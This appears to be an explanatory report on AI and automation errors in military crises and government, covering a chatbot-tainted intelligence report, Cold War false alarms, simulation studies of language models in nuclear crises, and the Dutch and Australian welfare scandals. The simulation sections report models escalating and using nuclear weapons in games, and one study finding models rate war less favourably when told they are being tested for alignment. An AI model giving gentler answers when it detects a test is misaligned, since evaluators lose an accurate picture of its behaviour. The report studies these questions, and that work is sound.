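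The sources also said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community and that the military had no common rules for catching them. If so, other false reports probably got past their authors too, though they may have concerned less dangerous subjects.

How close the United States and China came to fighting is a matter of judgement. A boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, as The Maritime Executive argues, but it would have taken several further steps to start a war. The nearest precedent suggests that the two governments might have contained the incident. In 1993 the United States said it had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships followed the ship, which waited at sea for about three weeks. China then agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American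 experts present, and the inspectors found none of the ingredients. The United States refused to apologise and the Chinese government was furious, but neither side opened fire.

American intelligence could therefore be badly wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo long before chatbots existed. But the inspectors in 1993 had China's consent, while in 2026 armed teams were preparing to board during a war, and the crew might have resisted. China also had a far stronger navy by then, which gave it more ways to respond.

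The Chinese government seems to have made no public comment on the 2026 incident, but a state-run newspaper covered it. The article, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), quoted Chinese analysts who wanted China and the US to set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming crises. This response was mild, which may have been easier because the boarding never happened.

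### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Computers had given false warnings of war before, when the stakes were much higher. In three famous Cold War cases, officers saw signs of a nuclear attack and had only minutes to judge whether they were real.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 (United States) | A large Soviet missile attack | Data from a training exercise got into the live warning system | Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing |
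| 3 and 6 June 1980 (United States) | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles, from two to 200 or more | A faulty chip that cost 46 cents | The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| 26 September 1983 (Soviet Union) | One American missile, then four more | Satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false |

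The two American alarms set off real preparations. In 1979 fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. But officers quickly found that the alarms were false by comparing the displays with the sensors that were supposed to be feeding them. Such comparisons were routine. A Senate inquiry found that over 18 months the American system had produced about 150 alarms serious enough for officers to confer about.

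Petrov had no second source that could confirm or rule out the attack in time. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), he had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in a real American first strike, and the satellite system had been on combat duty for only about a year. So he reported a false alarm. In terms of the calculation above, he started with a very low probability for an attack as small as the one reported and a low estimate of the system's accuracy. Another officer could have judged differently, since relations were terrible. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The article credits Petrov with averting nuclear war, which is more than the evidence supports, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

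As with these alarms, officials caught the error in the Chinese ship incident by checking the information behind the finished product. But they had a harder task than the American officers of 1979 and 1980, who knew they were looking at a computer display and could telephone the people who ran the radars. The report on the ship looked like the work of a human analyst. It also merged the manifest, the intercepts and the chatbot's guess into one text, so a reader could not easily see which statements had independent support. Petrov could be suspicious of his warning because he knew it came from a new system, but commanders who read about the ship had no such reason for doubt until somebody asked how the report had been made.

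The United States had more time because a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean, and it would have lost little by following the ship for another day. This makes an error about a slow target less dangerous than a false missile warning, provided that somebody uses the time to check.

### Accidents that did not escalate

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. It flew about 120 kilometres past the border and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's armed forces tracked it and did not retaliate. India admitted the launch two days later.

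Restraint was easier because a single missile with no warhead is an odd way to begin a war. Petrov had similarly doubted that a nuclear war would begin with only five missiles. The two countries were also not in a crisis, which puts Pakistan near the top row of the table. But in May 2025, India deliberately fired missiles of the same type at Pakistani air bases. If a stray one had crossed the border that week, Pakistani officers would have had good reason to think it was part of the attack.

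India and Pakistan already had an agreement to warn each other of missile tests, but it covered only ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. They also had a military hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not immediately used it to explain what had happened. India turned down Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. The accident ended peacefully even though the arrangements for handling accidents had not worked well.

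A much deadlier error did not lead to war either. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but, as at Minab, they relied on outdated records, which gave the embassy's old address. Many people in China did not believe the explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings. The Chinese government broke off military contacts and some arms-control talks with the United States, but it took no military action, and the United States later paid compensation.

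After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran had reason to think the attack was deliberate, because its forces had fought the US Navy in the Gulf that spring and again that morning. But about two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Some historians think Iranian leaders took the shootdown as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war against them. So a state that mistakes an accident for an attack may back down if it is weak enough. Software also contributed to the accident. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdown partly to decisions that procurement officials and contractors made while developing the ship's systems.

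These cases are good evidence that governments often absorb a serious accident without fighting. They are weaker evidence about accidents during a severe crisis between two nuclear powers, because hardly any of the known accidents happened during one. The risk of fighting also grows with the number of accidents. If a government has a 99% chance of absorbing each accident, it has about a 90% chance of absorbing all of the next ten and about a 37% chance of absorbing all of the next hundred.

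### Blaming the machine

Some people hope that states will forgive AI errors more easily than human ones. They reason that a state harmed by an AI error can choose not to retaliate without looking weak, since no one insulted or attacked it on purpose.

Governments already use claims of technical malfunction this way. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance aircraft with a large crew over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a technical malfunction, and Britain publicly accepted this explanation. A year later the BBC reported, citing Western defence sources, that the pilot had misunderstood an order and had meant to shoot the aircraft down. If that is right, the malfunction story was false, but it gave both governments a way to drop the matter. India's first statement about the BrahMos missile also blamed a technical malfunction. An Indian inquiry later found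 that officers had not followed procedure, and the air force dismissed three of them.

A government that attacked on purpose would blame a malfunction, just as an innocent one would, so the other side can learn almost nothing from the excuse alone. The excuse becomes believable when the government does something a guilty one would avoid, such as opening its records to a joint inquiry. With AI, this could mean showing a rival the logs of a secret military system, which few armed forces would want to do. The excuse may also become less believable with repetition. After a third reported malfunction at the same disputed border, the neighbour would probably suspect a deliberate test of its defences.

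Most survey research has instead measured how the public reacts in the country that uses the weapons. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how autonomous a weapon was and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. In another American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed they were more prone to error than weapons with human operators. A government that admits a malfunction may therefore lose support for the weapon at home, which gives it a reason to keep quiet or blame a person instead.

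Research on road accidents suggests that people are willing to blame a machine. When a partly automated car crashed, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. But if people blame the maker of a faulty car, they may also blame the government that sent a faulty weapon towards their coast.

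The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems* describes war games and surveys that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used to study how the side that suffers a loss reacts. Participants retaliated less aggressively when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. President Trump reacted similarly in 2019. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, he cancelled a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate. In these cases, it mattered that nobody had died, not whether a machine had made the mistake. States may therefore show restraint after a collision between uncrewed vessels, but this is less likely if a faulty system kills sailors.

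To test the hope directly, researchers would have to tell people that a foreign weapon had killed their own country's troops and vary whether the foreign government blamed an officer or an algorithm. Until there is more evidence of this kind, it seems unwise to rely on blaming an algorithm in a crisis.

### Rules for encounters at sea

Governments can also prepare for errors through confidence-building measures, such as notifying a rival of exercises, sharing information or setting up a hotline. These steps lower the risk of an unwanted war without limiting how many weapons any state has.

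A successful example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks between their navies. Ships watching the other side must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and must signal before certain manoeuvres. The two navies also agreed to report incidents through their attachés and to meet every year to review them. Dangerous encounters became less frequent afterwards. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, and it appears to be still in force between the United States and Russia.

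China and the United States have looser arrangements, including a 1998 consultation agreement and a non-binding 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea. China suspended some of their military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks on maritime safety resumed in 2024. None of these rules would have prevented the boarding in 2026, because it would have been a planned operation. A hotline call about the cargo might have helped if the Americans had been willing to ask and to believe the answer.

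In 2021, CNAS proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. States would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near those of other countries. They could also mark autonomous vehicles or keep them out of sensitive areas. Five years later, the agreement is still only a proposal.

Such rules are easier to check than limits on the technology itself. If a rule requires a vessel to keep its distance, the other navy can see whether it does so without access to the code. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, illustrate the difficulty of checking limits on technology with a 1987 nuclear treaty. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can do the same for software, and a state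 could install a different version after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not ready for military AI, and discuss confidence-building measures as another tool.

### Human control and the talks in Geneva

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and no binding agreement appears to have followed. It also covers only the final decision. People were in control in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the danger came from false warnings from their computer systems. A commitment on early-warning systems and intelligence reports would address that problem more directly, but would be harder to define.

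The broadest talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

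The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, governments gave a group of experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A proposal from seven countries to open negotiations failed, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A binding treaty is still possible in 2028, but Russia or the United States could block it.

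Some of the proposed rules would directly address malfunctions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for a ban on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Neither ban would apply to a chatbot that helps an analyst write a report, because a chatbot is not a weapon.

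### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a more general plan. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be ready for the G20 summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good.

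The Compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. American support looks doubtful because President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

Burnham's announcement does not mention military use, and the duty to report incidents would fall on the companies that develop AI. That duty would not have required the Pentagon to tell China or anyone else about the ship. Annual meetings like those under the 1972 agreement would be a better model for sharing such information, because naval officers from both sides used them to discuss specific incidents in private.

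## How speed and machine advice affect escalation

Hotlines and meetings between navies only help if people have time to use them. Automated systems can react to each other within seconds, which may be too fast for anyone to step in. AI can also affect a crisis more slowly, by advising the people who still make the decisions. Harmful interactions between automated systems at machine speed have already happened in financial markets, while most of the evidence about AI advice in a nuclear crisis comes from simulations.

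### A market crash as a model for a military clash

The usual example of the danger of speed is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. A joint report published that September by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission described roughly this sequence.

1. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's rule was to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
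2. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts. These programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much at any time, so they soon began selling too.
3. Few other buyers appeared, and the high-frequency programs passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were no more real buyers than before.
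5. The price of the contract fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes.
6. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.

The fall also spread to individual shares, some of which briefly sold for a cent. Both programs' rules were reasonable on their own, but the combination caused harm. Tying sales to volume normally stops a large seller from overwhelming the market, and limiting holdings protects a trading firm from sudden losses. Some economists think the regulators blamed the fund's program too much. Misuse may also have contributed, since a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders.

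Weapons could interact in a similar way. For example, one state's uncrewed boats might be programmed to switch on their targeting radar when a foreign vessel comes within two kilometres, and to fire if other vessels surround them. A rival's boats might be programmed to treat targeting radar as preparation to fire, and to respond by surrounding its source. Each set of rules might pass a sensible safety review, but together they would lead the first state's boats to open fire after a chance meeting.

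The faster each side responds, the less time people have to stop such a spiral. If each side answers the other with 10% more force, the force used will be more than ten times greater after 25 responses. Those 25 responses take about six days at six hours each, but 25 seconds at one second each. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that some writers call this danger "flash wars".

A naval clash would be harder to stop or undo than the market crash. The crash ended because the exchange could stop all the traders in the contract at once, under a rule written in advance. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades made at absurd prices. No authority can stop two navies at once or reverse a sinking. A state can pause its own boats but not its rival's, and may lose them if it pauses alone.

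In other respects the analogy overstates the danger. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, whereas rival weapons seldom meet. Boats take time to move and run out of ammunition. After a first clash, a government would usually still have to decide whether to send more forces, and it may be reluctant to if it has lost only machines. But because such encounters are rare, armed forces have little data on how rival systems would interact, and even trading firms, which had years of comparable data, were surprised by the crash.

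US regulators later extended automatic trading pauses to individual shares. An armed force could build a partial equivalent into its own systems, for instance by programming an uncrewed boat to withdraw after a first exchange of fire and wait for a person to decide what to do next. This would work best if the rival did the same.

### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from the US research institute RAND, used a war game to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a conventional conflict. Human players commanded forces that included crewed and autonomous systems in a future confrontation in East Asia.

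The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This follows Schelling's logic that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it gives up the power to back down. But handing that power to a machine also removes the person who might have noticed an error. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting a rival's signals, especially signals that the rival wants to de-escalate.

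The game is weak evidence about how often this would happen, because it was a single exploratory exercise and relied on its designers' expectations of how future autonomous weapons would behave, which may be wrong. It does suggest that commanders might choose faster settings at the worst moment, when they most want to look determined. RAND recommended more games with other scenarios.

### Early simulations with language models

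An AI system could affect escalation without being connected to a weapon, because it could advise people on whether to escalate, as an older RAND paper pointed out. Since 2024, researchers have studied this possibility by putting language models into simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Each simulation began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting scenario ten times, for a total of about 150 simulations.

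All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended to build up arms against each other. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to Fujimoto and Benz. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human teams with teams simulated by language models in a wargame. The human players were 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams, with 80 games for each set-up. In the scenario, a US aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and teams advised the president on how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams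 had to plan what to do next.

The more capable models resembled the human experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the expert teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models also seemed less likely than the experts to stay restrained. Among human teams that had made de-escalatory choices before the misfire, an estimated 65% made aggressive ones afterwards, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, these estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

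The models were poor imitations of people in other ways. Their simulated team members hardly ever disagreed. Describing every member as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the team's choices.

Half of the human teams learned that the AI weapon was highly accurate and half that it was not, but this had no significant effect on what they recommended. A larger study might have detected a modest effect, but the result suggests that officials may not adjust their plans much when they learn that a system is unreliable.

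### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

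| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

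GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it won 75% of its games when the scenario had one, mostly by escalating sharply. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the difference.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the more severe action. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, since it had chosen a less extreme action each time. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

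These results came from a game whose rules encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. Escalating therefore helped a model win, and conceding did little to help. Payne did not test human players under the same rules. He instead compared the models' behaviour with history, in which no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

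### How much the question affects the answer

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models, again including GPT-5.2, with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%.

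The length of the games accounts for part of the gap between this result and Payne's. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The actual figure was 95%, so the rules and the build-up of the crisis probably mattered as well.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got much higher rates by asking nine models for a single move at the end of a scripted crisis. The models advised a nuclear power whose leaders expected to win against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended launching in all 90 of its English-language runs. It had used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games against other models, and had chosen nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to the multiple-choice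 questions. A measure of GPT-5.2's aggressiveness therefore means little without a description of how the model was questioned.

Even the language used affected some models' recommendations. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It recommended a launch 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese, compared with 40% when given no instruction about language.

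Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that language models rated themselves less willing, on average, to start a war when told they were being tested. Twenty models, several of them released in 2026, rated their willingness from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. The average over thousands of ratings was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The chance of winning had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without that sentence, but of only eight with it. Civilian casualties had the largest effect for the other 12. A defence ministry that tells a model its values are being tested may therefore get a more peaceful answer than its officers will get when they use the model.

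This sensitivity could also be a reason for optimism. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used a small model from the French company Mistral to repeat part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its output to the lowest level they tested cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

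The results show that simple precautions in the prompt can help, at least with the model tested. But a user can just as easily change the prompt to get an aggressive plan, and a tired staff officer may not think about the prompt at all. An agency would have to set the instructions centrally and test them with the model it uses.

Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Officials could exploit this inconsistency by asking repeatedly and reporting only the answer they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, somebody who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting that recommendation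 at least once.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Nearly all of these studies treated the model's answer as the decision. Real governments are likely to use models to prepare assessments and options. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders might ignore a model's advice, or accept it too readily because of automation bias. None of the simulations measured which is more likely.

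Another difficulty is that the simulations have no real stakes. Payne suggests that fear restrained leaders in the Cuban missile crisis and that models may lack it. But the experts whom Lamparth and colleagues compared with models were in a war game too, and knew that nobody would die. Real leaders might be more cautious than those experts, or they might make worse decisions because they are frightened and short of sleep.

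Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and it isn't safe to assume that newer ones are better or worse. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study that tested 12 models newer than the main ones in Rivera and colleagues' study. It found similar problems, and better reasoning brought no improvement. An armed force would also give a model its own documents, tools and instructions, which could change the model's behaviour as much as a new version would. The simulations are therefore more useful for deciding what a buyer should test than for estimating the chance of war.

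### Could AI steady a crisis?

Some of the same researchers think AI could also make crises safer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of both 2024 studies, argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that AI could improve early warning and reduce the effects of fear, anger and fatigue. Lamparth and colleagues add that models could make war games much cheaper, so states could test many more ways to avoid inadvertent escalation.

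The case for better warning is strong in principle. In the earlier calculation, one alarm could raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 50%. If a second, independent system of the same quality detects nothing, the chance falls back to 1%. A state that would have struck after the first alarm can then wait with less risk. Stanislav Petrov had no second source in 1983, and AI that compared satellite images, radar and radio traffic within a minute or two might have given him one. But much of this benefit would disappear if the two systems shared a model or data, because the same fault could then affect both.

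Evidence is mixed on whether AI would widen the options leaders consider. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in a small sample of questions, the models often proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, all 14 responses that rejected the list suggested cooperating on certain conditions. A hurried staff might miss useful suggestions like these. But no model in Payne's games ever made a concession. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and an adviser that never suggested concessions would have left out that option. The models might have behaved differently under other rules, and rerunning the games with a reward for avoiding war would test this.

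Schneider worries most that leaders will trust the technology too much. In one of her earlier war games, players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. Its effects were uncertain, according to the game materials, but players tended to overlook this because they wanted a way out. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it. An AI system that seems to offer an escape from a crisis could have the same appeal.

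Faster analysis could still give leaders more time to think. If a leader has ten minutes to respond to a warning and software cuts the analysis from six minutes to one, nine minutes remain for the decision instead of four. Leaders keep the extra five minutes only if the armed forces don't use the faster analysis to act sooner, and competition with a rival gives them a reason to do so.

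## When automated government decisions fail at scale

Automated errors inside a state usually cause harm more slowly than a false warning of attack, through thousands of decisions that each look minor to the office making them. The best-documented cases concern welfare debts and post office accounts. Most did not involve AI in the modern sense, but they are still the closest precedents for what could happen as agencies use AI for similar decisions, because much of the damage came from how agencies treated the people affected.

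### How the harm builds up

These failures tend to begin when an agency applies a rule or model to a whole population and drops the checks that staff used to make. Australian welfare staff once followed up about 20,000 mismatches a year between tax and benefit records. After automation, the agency sent roughly that many letters a week. A mistake that a clerk might have noticed on a payslip could now reach thousands of people before anyone caught it.

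Automated debt schemes also move the burden of proof to the citizen. A government would normally have to prove a debt, but under these schemes people get a letter about a discrepancy and have to explain it, sometimes with payslips from years ago. Some Australians could not reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. If the software treats silence as agreement, people who struggle to reply are the most likely to end up with a false debt.

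Appeals correct few of these errors. Suppose an agency sends 100,000 false demands, 5% of the recipients appeal, and 80% of those win. The appeals correct 4,000 errors and leave 96,000. The agency can treat each appeal it loses as an isolated mistake, and may cite the low appeal rate as evidence that its demands are accurate.

Officials have reasons to defend the system. They may have promised savings, and the longer it runs, the more money they would have to return if they admitted it was wrong. No single office adds up the harm, which includes rent arrears, broken marriages and visits to the doctor.

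### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and adjusts the amount later. Until October 2019, the tax authority read the law to mean that parents who could not prove all their costs, or had not paid all of their own share, were entitled to none of that year's benefit. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading for years.

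For example, suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 80%, or €8,000. A parent who can prove payments of only €9,700 should have received €7,760. She would owe €240 under a proportionate rule, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay the full €8,000. These debts could add up over several years and several children. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes a mother whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000.

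Enforcement became harsher after 2013, when reports of benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs caused a political outcry. In 2014 officials stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing which had done anything wrong. Under the later compensation rules, published on 1848.nl, a site that tracks Dutch politics, official bias includes stopping a benefit without an individual assessment, demanding far too many documents and rejecting a claim over the slightest irregularity.

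The tax authority also had a risk-scoring model, developed in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits, which it used to select new or changed applications for manual checks, according to the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications as time allowed and made every entitlement decision themselves. In a written answer to parliament, also on 1848.nl, the government explained that staff received only a citizen number and did not learn why the model had selected a case. An official who receives a file this way may well assume there was a good reason for selecting it.

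Ministers acknowledged in a letter on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications site, that the model picked a disproportionate number of single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. Nationality was one of the model's inputs, and in July 2020 the data protection authority ruled this use unlawful. The tax authority had already stopped running the model in November 2019 because, according to another letter on the same site, it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

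The figures don't support the claim, made in many accounts of the scandal, that the model was its main cause. From 2014 to 2019 staff made about 92,000 checks on applications that the model had selected, and only about 26,000 of those concerned childcare benefit, according to an analysis on Officiële Bekendmakingen. A government table on Officiële Bekendmakingen appears to match the people selected against the list of recognised victims. It includes 4,451 childcare applicants, about a tenth of the 44,000 victims the government had recognised by October 2026. The share may be somewhat higher if the table omits people recognised later. But some of the 4,451 may have been harmed by a different check, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model was responsible even for them.

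The same table helps explain how a check could turn into a disaster. Officials asked 15,813 childcare applicants for more information, and 7,293 did not reply. Officials stopped the benefit for 6,332 people without sending them a reminder. Only 1,559 people lodged an objection, and 200 went to court.

The model therefore probably did more to make the harm unequal than to increase it. It sent poorer people and foreigners into a harsh system more often than others. With a proportionate rule and a reminder letter, most of them would have faced an annoying check and perhaps a small bill. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, reached a similar judgement. Its first conclusion was that wrong choices in designing, applying and amending the law had laid the basis for much of the misery.

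Officials had warnings in time to prevent some of this. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in March 2017 that it had acted unlawfully in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct that August. Managers did not act on Palmen's advice, and the affair became a national scandal only after persistent work by two members of parliament and several journalists.

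On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It concluded that the way officials ran the benefit violated basic principles of the rule of law, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid en de staatssecretaris* (2024). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

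Compensation has since become a huge administrative task. About 70,000 people have come forward and the budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* (October 2026). Palmen, the junior minister now in charge, hopes to finish by the end of 2027. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and had received a little over €40,000 on average by March, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). At that average, 44,000 parents would receive about €1.8 billion, so most of the budget must be for other things, such as further damages, debts and the cost of running the scheme.

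Parents with larger losses can ask for more, but about 9,000 of them were waiting for the committee that assesses actual damage. At its pace, clearing the queue would have taken 15 years, so the government asked them to switch to faster routes with standard amounts. The bill may also grow, because on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

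### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used a simple formula, not machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held income figures for longer periods, so the software divided them evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they claim a benefit. Their total income of A$16,900 averages A$650 over 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates that the agency overpaid them by A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. The agency then demands A$3,250, although the student reported their income correctly and owes nothing.

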